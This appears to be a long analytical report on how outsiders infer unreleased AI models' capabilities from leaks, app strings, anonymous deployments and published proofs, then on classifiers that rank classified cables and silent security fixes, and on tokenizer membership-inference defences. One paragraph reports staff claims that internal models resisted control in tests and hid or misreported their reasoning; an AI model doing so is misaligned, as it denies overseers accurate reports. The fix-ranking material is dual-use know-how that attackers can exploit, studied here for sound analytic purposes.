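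The code revealed several unreleased features. Programmers often keep unfinished features turned off with switches called flags. *Inside Claude Code*, another newsletter article, lists a voice interface, a way of sending demanding tasks to the cloud, and Kairos, an assistant that would keep working in the background while the user was idle. Finding these features took technical skill but little inference, because readers could see the code for them. The features also belong to the software around the model, so a background mode shows what Anthropic was considering selling but not how well any model could work unsupervised.

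The comments in the code came closer to revealing capabilities, because they gave false-claim rates for a model called Capybara. Its eighth version made false claims 29 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for the fourth. By Anthropic's own measure, then, the later version was less truthful than the earlier one, but the figures support no broader conclusion. The press accounts don't explain what Anthropic counted as a false claim or which tasks it used, and the rate could be quite different on other tasks. VentureBeat read too much into such figures when it told competitors that they showed the "ceiling" of current performance.

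Outsiders' interpretations were less reliable than the code. VentureBeat was probably wrong to conclude that Capybara was a variant of Claude 4.6. Five days earlier, the leaked draft had used the name for a new tier above Opus, and in April Anthropic presented Opus 4.6 as the model that Mythos Preview had surpassed. However, Anthropic may have reused the code name or given an early version a different number. *Inside Claude Code* also calls Capybara a Claude 4.6 variant, but this adds little support if the newsletter relied on the same online commentary.

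Roy Paz, a security researcher who had also examined the Mythos files, told Fortune that Anthropic would probably release a "fast" and a "slow" version of the new model. He based this on its apparently larger context window, which was weak evidence because a developer can give a single model a large context window. Anthropic released one Mythos Preview in April. When it later offered two versions, Fable and Mythos, they differed in their safeguards. Paz was right that the company was preparing a launch, but the draft post had already shown that.

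Claude Code also had an "undercover mode" for contributing to public software projects. It instructed the model to keep internal information, including code names such as Capybara, out of the notes that accompany each change. Anthropic had evidently considered that those notes could reveal an unreleased model, but the package it published contained the code names.

### Strings in apps and notices from partners

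Developers often add parts of a new product to an app before announcing the product. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that Tibor Blaho, a software engineer who regularly examines OpenAI's apps, had found hidden options in ChatGPT's Mac app for opening and force-quitting something called Operator. This suggested that OpenAI was about to release an agent that could control a computer. It released Operator three days after the report.

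The labels didn't describe what Operator could do, so this was an inference, mainly about timing. It was an easy one because Bloomberg had reported in November that OpenAI was planning to release an agent with that name in January. The labels added to the evidence for that release. Blaho also found unpublished tables on OpenAI's website that compared the agent with its competitors. This accidental disclosure provided the most precise fact about Operator's capability, a score of 38.1 percent on OSWorld, a test of computer use. OpenAI published the same figure at the launch.

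Changelogs seem to have produced fewer documented discoveries of unannounced models, perhaps because developers normally write entries about things they have already released. But entries are sometimes published too early. In August 2025, GitHub, which offers OpenAI's models to programmers, published a notice about GPT-5 before OpenAI had launched it. Readers learned that there would be four versions and that GitHub expected better reasoning and code. GitHub soon removed the notice, but The Verge had already reported it. OpenAI could not have prevented this disclosure by checking its own documents. Researchers can infer more from security updates, since they can sometimes tell that a code change fixes an unannounced flaw.

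### Anonymous models on public sites

Some developers test an unreleased model on a public site under an invented name. Users can question the model as much as they like, and many try to work out who made it. The examples below come from Chatbot Arena and OpenRouter, a site that gives programmers access to models from many companies.

| Name and site | Clues | Common guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
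| gpt2-chatbot, Chatbot Arena, April 2024 | Answers that named OpenAI as the developer; the same reaction to reserved markers as OpenAI's models | GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 | OpenAI confirmed that a model with a very similar name was GPT-4o |
| Quasar Alpha, OpenRouter, April 2025 | Identifiers in OpenAI's format; a writing style close to GPT-4.5's | A new OpenAI model | An early version of GPT-4.1 |
| Hunter Alpha, OpenRouter, March 2026 | Answers that described a Chinese model; the same training cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot | DeepSeek's next model | An early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |

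These are inferences, since no single clue stated the answer. They identified the right developer in two cases, but many users expected gpt2-chatbot to be a bigger step in OpenAI's series than GPT-4o. What a model says about its maker is weak evidence, because developers train models on text written by other models, and a model can pick up the wrong name from that text. A model's reaction to reserved markers is better evidence because it depends on the tokenizer. Even so, developers borrow each other's tokenizers, and many companies copy the format of OpenAI's interface so that customers can switch to them easily.

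Hunter Alpha shows how a strong expectation can make weak clues look convincing. Programmers had been waiting months for a new DeepSeek model, and most of the confidence that Hunter Alpha was one must have come from that expectation. The model's description of itself as Chinese was about equally likely from any Chinese developer, so the likelihood ratio between DeepSeek and Xiaomi was close to 1. The matching cutoff date was slightly better evidence, though several companies could easily have stopped collecting text in the same month.

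Survivorship bias probably affects this short list as well. In all three cases the capability was already visible. Anyone could measure how well Quasar Alpha wrote code, and observers inferred who had made it. Identifying OpenAI as the maker showed that the company had an unreleased model at least that good, but not what else it had.

### Proofs from unreleased models

OpenAI has deliberately revealed some unreleased models by publishing their results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published about a month before GPT-6 Astra's release, presented ten results from an internal version of the model, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not report how many other problems the model had failed to solve at that price. The published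 proofs could be the same whether the model succeeded in ten of ten attempts or ten of a thousand, though the first would indicate much greater mathematical ability.

Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that the results showed Astra could do real mathematics but not how much better it was than the best public models. To find that out, an outsider would have to give a public model the same problems and a similar budget. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This makes the results less original than OpenAI first suggested, though not necessarily wrong.

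In September 2026, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this model as more powerful than Astra. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model and gave more of the information that had been missing in the summer. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results.

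If each family answered one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems. The true figure may be higher, because a family may cover several problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved others. Errors would lower the figure. OpenAI also chose the problems, so the rate can't be compared with that of a model tested on a different list.

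A correct proof of an open problem is unusually good evidence of a capability, because the model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had found before, and mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the company. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have such a translation. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, which left 719. Mathematicians had not yet independently confirmed the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

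OpenAI put the computation behind the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding that solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. Someone who saw only the three-hour results could seriously underestimate what the same kind of model can do with more computation.

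By publishing these proofs, OpenAI deliberately disclosed the model's mathematical ability, but readers could also use them to infer other skills. Proving theorems and attacking software both require long chains of exact reasoning, so a reader of the ten Astra results might have expected the model to be good at hacking. That would have been correct. About a week later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But this is one case, and developers can train the two skills separately, as Anthropic showed when it avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

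### What companies and employees say

A company can also describe a model that it doesn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's risk report, which says Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for programming, agent work and generating data. The company said the gain was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. This gave readers a ranking and a rough upper limit on the improvement, which is more than they got from the leaked Mythos draft.

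Employees' accounts are usually vaguer. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people. According to Business Today's summary, *Stop training new models*, the internal models were far more capable than the public ones, with rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) adds that researchers had found the models hard or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it.

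It was no surprise that the companies had better models internally, since every developer has to train a model before releasing it. The size of the gap and the trouble with control would be more informative, but the summaries contain no test scores for judging either. According to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Both replies fit the employees' account, but a company with only slightly better internal models could have given the same answers.

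The number of people cited also gives less support than it seems to, because colleagues at one company see the same test results and hear the same discussions. Twenty of them may be repeating a few shared observations, as with the Curveball reports on Iraq. Employees who criticise their own managers risk their jobs, which makes them more credible, but many also own shares that could rise in value if the company gains a reputation for powerful technology. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (September 2026) called similar warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but considered it reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models.

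According to Business Today's November coverage, an unreleased research version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This claim is easier to test than the anonymous statements. If other mathematicians can examine the proof and find it correct, it would be stronger evidence of the model's abilities than all those statements together.

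## Classifiers that rank documents and code changes by likely sensitivity

Somebody had to notice the right file to find the leaked drafts and app strings. When reviewers or outsiders face thousands of documents, a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can rank which to read first. Its builders collect public items whose sensitivity they already know, such as declassified cables that still carry their original markings. The program learns which words and other features are more common among the sensitive items, then scores each new item. Reviewers start with the highest scores and continue until they run out of time.

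Three figures describe how well these classifiers work. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the classifier flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive. The main tests use diplomatic cables and software changes, where researchers can compare the classifier's answers with official records.

### Nearly a million diplomatic cables

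In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues analyzed 981,083 cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1978. Officials had marked each one Unclassified, Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret. The researchers used only information that existed before a cable went out: the message text, subject line, keywords, topic tags, sender and recipient, and responsible office. They turned each of these into a list of counts, such as how often each of 15,000 common words appears in the message.

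Seven standard classifiers then voted on each cable, with double weight for the best two. The combined vote was right 87 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for logistic regression alone, one of the simplest of the seven. Souza and colleagues measured accuracy using cross-validation with three groups of cables.

The paper tests four definitions of a sensitive cable. The false positive rates below are calculated from its recall for the less sensitive group. All figures are percentages.

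| Sensitive group | Compared with | Share sensitive | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential and Secret | Unclassified | 62 | 90 | 19 | 89 |
| Confidential and Secret | Unclassified and Limited Official Use | 34 | 78 | 8 | 84 |
| Secret | All others | 6 | 62 | 1 | 80 |
| Confidential and Secret | Unclassified, with Limited Official Use left out | 47 | 92 | 6 | 93 |

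In the paper's best-known result, the method finds 90 percent of classified cables with under 11 percent false positives. That 11 percent is the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The false positive rate as usually defined, the share of unclassified cables that were flagged, is 19 percent. The difference matters a great deal when sensitive items are rare.

Results improved when the researchers left out Limited Official Use, a marking that had no clear definition. The Secret task has the highest accuracy, 96.6 percent, but a program that never called anything Secret would have been right 93.6 percent of the time. The paper's AUC figures should measure how well the scores rank the cables, but they match what one would get from the yes-or-no answers alone, so they probably understate the quality of the ranking.

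Some features are much more useful than others. For the broadest definition of sensitivity, the percentages were:

| Information used | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | 88 | 22 | 87 |
| Subject line | 91 | 32 | 82 |
| Topic tags | 88 | 39 | 79 |
| Keywords | 84 | 41 | 77 |
| Responsible office | 92 | 58 | 72 |
| Sender and recipient | 95 | 81 | 66 |
| All six | 90 | 19 | 89 |

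A classifier that uses only the sender and recipient has the highest recall, but it is nearly useless because it flags almost every cable. Its precision is 66 percent, and flagging every cable would give 62 percent. The subject line does surprisingly well for a few words of text. Combining features helps most with the hardest task, identifying Secret cables. The message text alone identified 36 percent of them, and all six features together identified about 61 percent.

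A historian would expect most of the patterns behind these results. Of the 723 cables from the strategic arms negotiators to the State Department, 93 percent were Secret, as were 73 percent of the cables with the keyword "mutual force reductions" and five of the 4,213 about meats. The classifier helps because it can also combine thousands of weaker clues and apply them to a million cables.

### Withdrawn cables, missing cables and wrong labels

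The National Archives had withdrawn another 410,539 cables and released only their metadata. Officials had originally marked 5.2 percent of these cables Secret, compared with 5.3 percent of the released ones. At least 73 percent had been Unclassified, compared with about half of the released ones. Souza and colleagues explain that reviewers withheld many of the withdrawn cables to protect personal information, not national security.

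A classifier trained on the original markings would give low scores to many cables that reviewers later decided to withhold, because it would have learned what diplomats considered secret in the 1970s, while the reviewers were also looking for things like names and medical details. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which kind of sensitivity it should find, and then get examples of that kind.

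Another 128,026 cables, disproportionately the more secret ones, have metadata but no usable text. The text is missing for 22 percent of the Secret cables, compared with 6.5 percent of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. The database holds only 38 percent of the texts in a category reserved for the most senior officials. According to the National Archives, the State Department lost some of the data when it changed computer systems and deliberately deleted some telegrams. Many of the gaps coincide with controversial decisions by Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, though Souza and colleagues do not infer a motive.

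The released cables are thus a biased sample. Training data drawn from them has too few of the most sensitive cables and none marked Top Secret, which the collection doesn't include. The archivists also discarded many routine records about visas and staff. The experiment then dropped cables with blank fields, which raised the share of sensitive ones from 50 to 62 percent and made high precision easier to achieve.

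Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. Among the highest-scoring cables labelled Unclassified, the researchers found hundreds that were mislabelled in the database. The text of one, a report on the Japanese government's sensitivity about American inspections of its nuclear facilities, showed that it had been Confidential. Officials had also sent some Secret cables again as Unclassified. Other cables really were Unclassified but probably shouldn't have been, such as an informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. Two experts who judged the disputed cables without seeing the markings agreed more often with the classifier than with the officials.

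The classifier also missed cables whose importance wasn't visible in the text. One Secret cable only confirms a week's hotel booking in Cairo for two men. Their mission may have been sensitive, or someone may have chosen the wrong marking. The government had never published a controlled test of how often two officials would mark the same cable differently. Without one, nobody can say how close 87 percent accuracy is to the best that any classifier could do.

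The State Department later tried this approach in a pilot in 2022 and 2023. It says it trained a classifier on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, and that the classifier matched their decisions on 1997 cables at least 97 percent of the time. Training on release decisions instead of the original markings was an improvement. But the agreement rate means little without the recall for cables the reviewers withheld. If they released 95 percent of the cables, a program that released everything would agree with them 95 percent of the time.

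### When one item in a hundred is sensitive

Most collections contain a much smaller share of sensitive items than the cables did. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are sensitive and a classifier with 90 percent recall flags 90 of them. Its precision then depends mainly on how many of the 9,900 harmless documents it also flags.

| | False positive rate of 11% | False positive rate of 19% |
|---|---|---|
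| Sensitive documents flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 1,089 | 1,881 |
| Precision | 7.6% | 4.6% |

At the cable paper's actual false positive rate of 19 percent, precision is 4.6 percent, so about 21 of every 22 flagged documents are harmless. Precision is this low because a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/19, or about 4.7, which is weak evidence when the prior odds are 1 to 99. Mistaking the paper's 11 percent figure for the false positive rate would give a precision of 7.6 percent.

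The flags can still save a lot of work, because reviewers would find 90 of the 100 sensitive documents by reading 1,971 documents instead of 10,000. They would probably find many of the 90 early if they started with the highest scores. But the classifier could not safely decide what to release, because an archive that published all 8,029 unflagged documents without further review would expose the other 10 sensitive ones.

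With the rates from the Secret task, a stricter classifier would have a precision of about 38 percent but would miss 38 of the 100 sensitive documents. All these figures assume that the error rates stay the same in the new collection. They might change, because its harmless documents could be easier or harder to recognise than those in the experiment.

### Security fixes that nobody announced

Researchers have faced this shortage of sensitive items most often in software security. Open-source developers record each change as a commit, which contains the altered lines and usually a short message. When a commit fixes a security flaw, disclosure guidelines advise developers not to say so in the message, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before users have updated. But the altered lines are public, and a classifier can try to recognise the fix from them.

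Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FIXSEEKER*, collected 11,900 fixes for flaws listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. More than 70 percent changed the code in several separate places. For example, a developer may add a check to one function and change another to respond when the check fails. Fixseeker links such places if one calls the other, they share data, one controls whether the other runs, or they contain the same edit. A neural network then learns which patterns of linked changes are typical of fixes.

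The researchers tested the classifier on four of the six languages, first with equal numbers of fixes and other commits, then with 25 other commits for every fix. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 only if both are perfect. An F1 of 0.50 could mean that the classifier finds half of the fixes and that half of the commits it flags are fixes.

| Language | F1, equal numbers | F1, one fix to 25 others | Fixes found in 5% of changed lines | Fixes found in 20% of changed lines |
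|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 0.86 | 0.50 | 64% | 90% |
| Java | 0.84 | 0.42 | 81% | 94% |
| Python | 0.83 | 0.49 | 75% | 93% |
| PHP | 0.83 | 0.43 | 63% | 91% |

The last two columns measure the effort saved. Reviewers who read the changes in order of their scores would find 63 to 81 percent of the fixes in the first 5 percent of the lines, compared with about 5 percent in a random order. However, part of the saving may come from commit length. Earlier research found that security fixes tend to be small, so reviewers who read the shortest changes first would also find more than 5 percent of the fixes in the first 5 percent of the lines.

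The test was also easier than real monitoring. Cheng and colleagues removed commits from the harmless group if their messages contained security-related words, because some might have been unlisted fixes. This kept the labels cleaner but probably also removed ordinary commits that look like fixes. Fixes are also much rarer than one in 26. *Silent Vulnerability-fixing Commit Identification Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Vo, Vu and Nguyen, 2023) reports 2,828 known fixes among 2,462,900 commits, or about one in 870. The true share must be somewhat higher, since nobody has a list of the fixes that developers never announced.

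If the extra commits resemble those in the test, adding them hardly changes the percentage of all fixes that appear in the first 5 percent of lines. But with 33 times as many commits, reviewers have to read about 33 times as much code for each fix they find.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VFDelta*, used a test set with a share of vulnerability fixes closer to realistic. Their Java test set had 242 fixes among 87,699 commits, or one in 362, and none of its projects appeared in the training data. VFDelta flagged roughly 333 commits, of which about 95 were fixes, giving a precision of 28.5 percent and a recall of 39 percent. An older method, VulFixMiner, found 54 percent of the fixes in the same test, but only 11 percent of the commits it flagged were fixes. Yang and colleagues prefer higher precision because developers stop trusting a tool that raises too many false alarms. Reviewers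 who read the first 5 percent of lines in VFDelta's ranking would find 63 percent of the fixes.

A method's results can vary widely between datasets. Vo and colleagues report that their VFFinder method found 71 percent of the fixes within 50,000 changed lines, or 0.02 percent of the total. When Cheng and colleagues tested the earlier version of VFFinder on their own C and C++ data, it found 40 percent of the fixes in 5 percent of the lines. The ratio of fixes to other commits was similar in both tests, so something else about the data must have made the first test much easier.

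### Unfamiliar projects

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) combined 20 of these datasets, more than 180,000 commits in total, and trained 270 models to find out what such classifiers learn. They capped the false positive rate at a strict 0.5 percent and measured how many fixes the models missed. The figures below are for CodeBERT, a small model that many earlier methods use. In the familiar case, commits from the same project can be in both the training and the test data.

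| What the model sees | Fixes missed, familiar projects | Fixes missed, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Message and code | 39% | 69% |
| Message only | 47% | 67% |
| Code only | 85% | 99% |

Most of the success came from the commit messages, which are of little use when developers deliberately leave security out of them. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the builders of several datasets had found the fixes by searching messages for security-related words. With the code alone, the model relied heavily on the habits of particular projects. A classifier can learn that commits in a certain style from a certain project are often fixes, which doesn't help with a project it has never seen. The cable experiment may have had the same weakness, since cables between the same offices could appear in both its training and test data.

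Larger models did better, but every model that saw only code missed at least 80 percent of the fixes in unfamiliar projects. In 10,000 commits with 100 fixes, a model that missed exactly 80 percent would find 20 fixes and raise about 50 false alarms, a precision of 29 percent. If only one commit in 870 were a fix, it would find two and still raise about 50 false alarms. VFDelta did considerably better, also on unfamiliar projects, but its results cover a different language and only 242 fixes, and Loose and colleagues didn't test it on their data.

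The strict test is probably also too pessimistic, because some of the labels are wrong. Security experts checked 200 commits and found that 7.6 percent of those labelled harmless were not. A perfect classifier would flag these commits, and the test would count them as false positives. Its false positive rate would then appear to be 15 times the permitted rate, and it would fail the test.

The labels for fixes are less reliable when the fix has no CVE number, which publicly identifies a known flaw. The experts judged 91 percent of the labels correct for fixes with a CVE number. Of the fixes without one, only 29 percent fixed something that an attacker could plausibly have exploited, though 67 percent changed something relevant to security. Sawadogo, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Catch Security Patches* that a commit without a CVE number can still be a security fix,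 citing a survey in which only 9 percent of maintainers requested a CVE number after fixing a flaw.

Loose and colleagues examined fixes with CVE numbers that their largest model had missed. In 54 percent of them, the changed lines contained no recognisable sign of a security problem, because the importance of the change depended on how the rest of the program worked and what an attacker could control. Giving the models more of the surrounding code did not reliably improve their results. Human experts spent most of their checking time recovering that context.

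### Asking a language model instead

A general-purpose language model can judge a commit or document without special training. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to Agents*, tested several models on PatchDB, a widely used collection of fixes. GPT-4o, working as an agent that could request more information about a commit, reached a precision of 86 percent with a false positive rate of 14.4 percent. Both figures can be correct only if nearly half or more of the test commits were fixes. If one commit in a hundred were a fix, precision would be below 7 percent at the same false positive rate, even if the agent found every fix.

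Another variant in that study did better overall, but its instructions included the CVE number where one existed. A CVE number largely reveals the answer, so this result is not evidence that a model can recognise a fix before anyone has announced it.

Language models may also have memorised the fixes they are tested on, because their training data includes much of the public internet, including code repositories and security advisories. Loose and colleagues found that when they showed Claude Opus 4.7 only a code change, with no access to the web, it repeatedly answered with the correct CVE or commit number, evidently because it had seen those fixes in training. A test on old fixes therefore can't show how well such a model would recognise a new one. They wanted to test another model, GLM-4.7, only on flaws published after its training ended, but their dataset contained only 18 such flaws.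 On the older data, GLM-4.7 did about as well as much smaller models with special training.

Companies that don't publish their source code release only compiled programs, which are harder to read. In *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025), 19 code models struggled to recognise security fixes in such programs from instructions alone. They needed training on examples, and did better when a tool had first translated the compiled program into something like source code.

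### One ranking for reviewers and attackers

A ranking of likely security fixes helps a company decide which updates to install first, but an attacker can use it to look for flaws that other people haven't yet repaired. Loose and colleagues cite a median delay of 25 days between a fix and its announcement. Han and colleagues describe a flaw whose fix appeared in May 2023 but whose CVE number wasn't published until November 2024. Attackers exploited it widely during that time because most users didn't know they needed the update.

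A company using the ranking to protect itself has to find nearly every fix that affects it, so a recall of 39 percent is poor protection, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. A precision of 28.5 percent might satisfy either of them if checking a flagged change took an hour, but the attacker would still have to work out how to exploit the flaw. It is easier for the company to install every update promptly, without knowing which ones matter.

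Reviewers of government records have a clear advantage because they can train a classifier on both withheld and released documents, while outsiders have only the released ones and a few metadata fields. An AI developer would have a similar advantage if it used a classifier to check its own documents before publication. It knows what it has withheld and what its models can do, and it could keep the classifier private.

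### What a classifier for AI artifacts would need

A regulator might want to rank model cards, tokenizers or whole releases by how likely they are to involve an undisclosed dangerous capability. Liu and colleagues took a modest step in that direction by fitting regression trees to 92 open models, but the trees predict only ordinary abilities. The studies of cables and software fixes include no tests on AI artifacts.

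Trustworthy labels would be hardest to get. Cables had four official markings, and fixes have CVE numbers. The closest equivalent for AI models is the capability level that a developer assigns, but developers sometimes assign a level as a precaution. A classifier trained on those levels would learn how cautious each company is as well as how capable its models are. Fixes without CVE numbers pose a similar problem, because many of them improved security without closing a flaw that an attacker could have exploited. There would also be too few positive examples for a classifier to learn a pattern. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

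Experts could supply labels instead. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a risk index for AI tools used in biology, in which people rated 57 tools and put 13 in the group that most needed action. These ratings could be used to train a classifier, but 57 examples are very few compared with 981,083 cables. The classifier would also inherit the raters' opinions, including any mistakes about what a tool can do. A fair test would have to include tools that the raters hadn't seen and use laboratory or benchmark results to check the ratings.

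Examples of what developers withheld would be just as important, but outsiders don't have them. If a company removes the most revealing results from its model cards, a classifier trained on those cards has no examples of them to learn from. It may even learn to treat cards with detailed risk sections as the dangerous ones, because careful companies write more. The withdrawn cables kept their metadata, so researchers could count them and compare them with the rest, but no public list shows which tests an AI company ran and left out. Auditors with confidential access could build such a list across several companies, though they might not be free to share a classifier trained on it.

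The patterns would also have to persist as models change. When Loose and colleagues trained and tested the same small model on successive periods, its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the test period moved later. They attribute the drop mainly to changes in the mix of projects and the share of commits that were fixes. AI releases change faster, as new developers appear and companies stop reporting familiar tests, and model cards already vary widely in structure. A classifier might learn to associate one company's format with high capability, then fail on the first release from another company.

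Researchers could check for this with a test similar to the one on unfamiliar projects. They could leave out every model from one developer, train on the others, rank the missing developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. They could also train on releases up to a certain date and record their ranking of later models before anyone publishes those models' test results. With perhaps a dozen important developers, either method would give only a rough estimate of the error rates. A regulator could still use the ranking to decide which model to test first, as long as it didn't treat a low score as a reason to skip testing.

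## Whether hiding or blurring metadata protects a capability

A developer may publish less about its models, or publish less precise information, to keep outsiders from estimating what they can do. This is less effective when many observable things vary with the hidden fact. A model's size, for example, affects its price, speed, recall of obscure facts and the width of its final layer. If the developer hides one of these, outsiders can still measure the others.

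### Four forms of obfuscation

| Form | Example | What outsiders can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | Leaving the parameter count out of the model card | Factual recall, memorised texts, price and speed |
| Coarsening | Giving the token count as "more than 10 trillion" | The lower limit |
| Reordering or randomising | Choosing a tokenizer's merges partly at random | The list of tokens |
| Falsifying | Making the final layer look wider than it is | Every sign of size except width |

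Removing a fact hides it completely only if nothing else outsiders can see depends on it. An internal model's exact score on a private test nearly meets this condition, because nobody outside can run the model or the test. A model's size affects things outsiders can see, so they can estimate it within a factor of about three for many models whose developers withhold it. If the developer used to publish a fact, its absence is also evidence.

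Blurring a figure prevents only the inferences that need a more precise one. Suppose Meta had described Llama 3.1 405B as trained on "more than 10 trillion tokens" instead of 15.6 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the training compute would still be at least 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be enough to show that the model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, but not to compare it with a close competitor.

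Randomising or falsifying metadata makes it less reliable as evidence. Suppose a certain statement appears in the model cards of 90 percent of models with some ability and 10 percent of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 9. If developers used a coin toss to decide whether the statement appeared in half of all cards, the shares would become 70 and 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 2.3. This would weaken the inference equally for criminals, customers and auditors.

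### Hiding a website in a tokenizer

Jain and colleagues published the most direct test of such defences in October 2026. They used the 4,133 websites from Tong and colleagues' earlier experiments to examine whether a developer can publish a tokenizer without revealing which websites it was trained on.

Their explanation of the leak starts from how a tokenizer records frequencies. In a simplified model, a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the training text to pass a threshold. Common strings pass whether or not a particular site is included, so they are no evidence of whether it was. A string that is rare elsewhere but frequent on the site may pass only if the site is included.

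In an invented example, a product name becomes a token if it occurs at least 1,000 times, and the site uses it 500 times. An outsider doesn't know how often the name occurs elsewhere, but considers any number from 0 to 1,250 equally likely. Without the site, the name needs at least 1,000 occurrences elsewhere, which has a probability of 20 percent. With the site, it needs only 500, and the probability is 60 percent. The likelihood ratio for the site's inclusion is therefore 3 if the outsider finds the token and 0.5 if not.

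The best possible test under this model multiplies the ratios for all the site's strings. This assumes the strings are independent, which isn't quite true, because each token added to a fixed-size vocabulary leaves less room for others. The outsider also doesn't know the real background frequencies, so Jain and colleagues approximate them with shadow tokenizers like those in Tong and colleagues' experiments. They measure how much of a site's text the published tokenizer encodes with rare tokens, then compare this with the results from shadow tokenizers trained without the site.

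With no defence, this method had an AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.750 for vocabularies of 80,000 tokens and 0.875 for 200,000, compared with 0.693 and 0.771 for Tong and colleagues' best method. It needs only 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of excluded sites, it found fewer included sites than Tong and colleagues' method did for vocabularies up to 140,000 tokens, and slightly more for larger ones (36.8 against 34.6 percent at 200,000).

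Jain and colleagues then tested several defences, first against an outsider using the ordinary method and then against one who knows about the defence and adapts to it. These are the results for vocabularies of 200,000 tokens.

| Defence | AUC, ordinary method | AUC, adapted method |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens most distinctive of included sites | 0.548 | 0.694 |
| Delete tokens that occur fewer than 64 times | 0.609 | 0.761 |
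| Delete tokens that occur fewer than 256 times | Not given | About 0.591 |
| Choose the order of merges partly at random | Not given | 0.710 to 0.712 |
| Limit how much each site can add to the counts | Not given | 0.725 |

Randomising the merges does little because their order did not reveal the site. The AUC hardly changed as the researchers added more randomness. It is lower than the 0.875 for undefended tokenizers, but it isn't clear how much of the difference the defence caused, because the study gives no undefended result for exactly the same set-up and its targeted-deletion experiment starts from 0.822.

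Deleting rare tokens removes part of the evidence, but it can leave a trace. If the tokenizer had a token for a shop's product name and the developer deletes it, the tokenizer has to split the name into several shorter pieces. The shop's pages take more tokens than before, while pages from sites without such a token hardly change. An outsider can find this difference by measuring how compactly the tokenizer encodes each site. With targeted deletion, adjusting the weights on the original measurements raised the AUC from 0.548 to 0.653, and measuring compactness raised it to 0.694.

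The only defence that brought the result close to guessing deleted about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. A smaller vocabulary splits texts into more tokens, which take more compute to process, though Jain and colleagues don't report the increase in this case. Milder deletion may achieve nothing. In another comparison, deleting tokens that occur fewer than 32 times left the AUC at 0.877. For the smallest vocabulary, the AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.823, probably because the researchers retuned the method for the defended tokenizers but used a fixed formula for the undefended ones.

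Deletion worked better against confident identifications. After deletion, the new method found only about 13 to 16 percent of the included sites at the same 1 percent false alarm rate. But the older method still found 22 to 31 percent, so an outsider who wanted few false alarms could switch back to it.

Tests on small vocabularies can make a defence look better than it is. Limiting each site's contribution gave an AUC of 0.523, close to guessing, with 12,000 tokens, but 0.725 with 200,000. All the tests used one kind of tokenizer and English web pages, and they assumed that the outsider has similar text and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer. Jain and colleagues don't rule out a defence that works.

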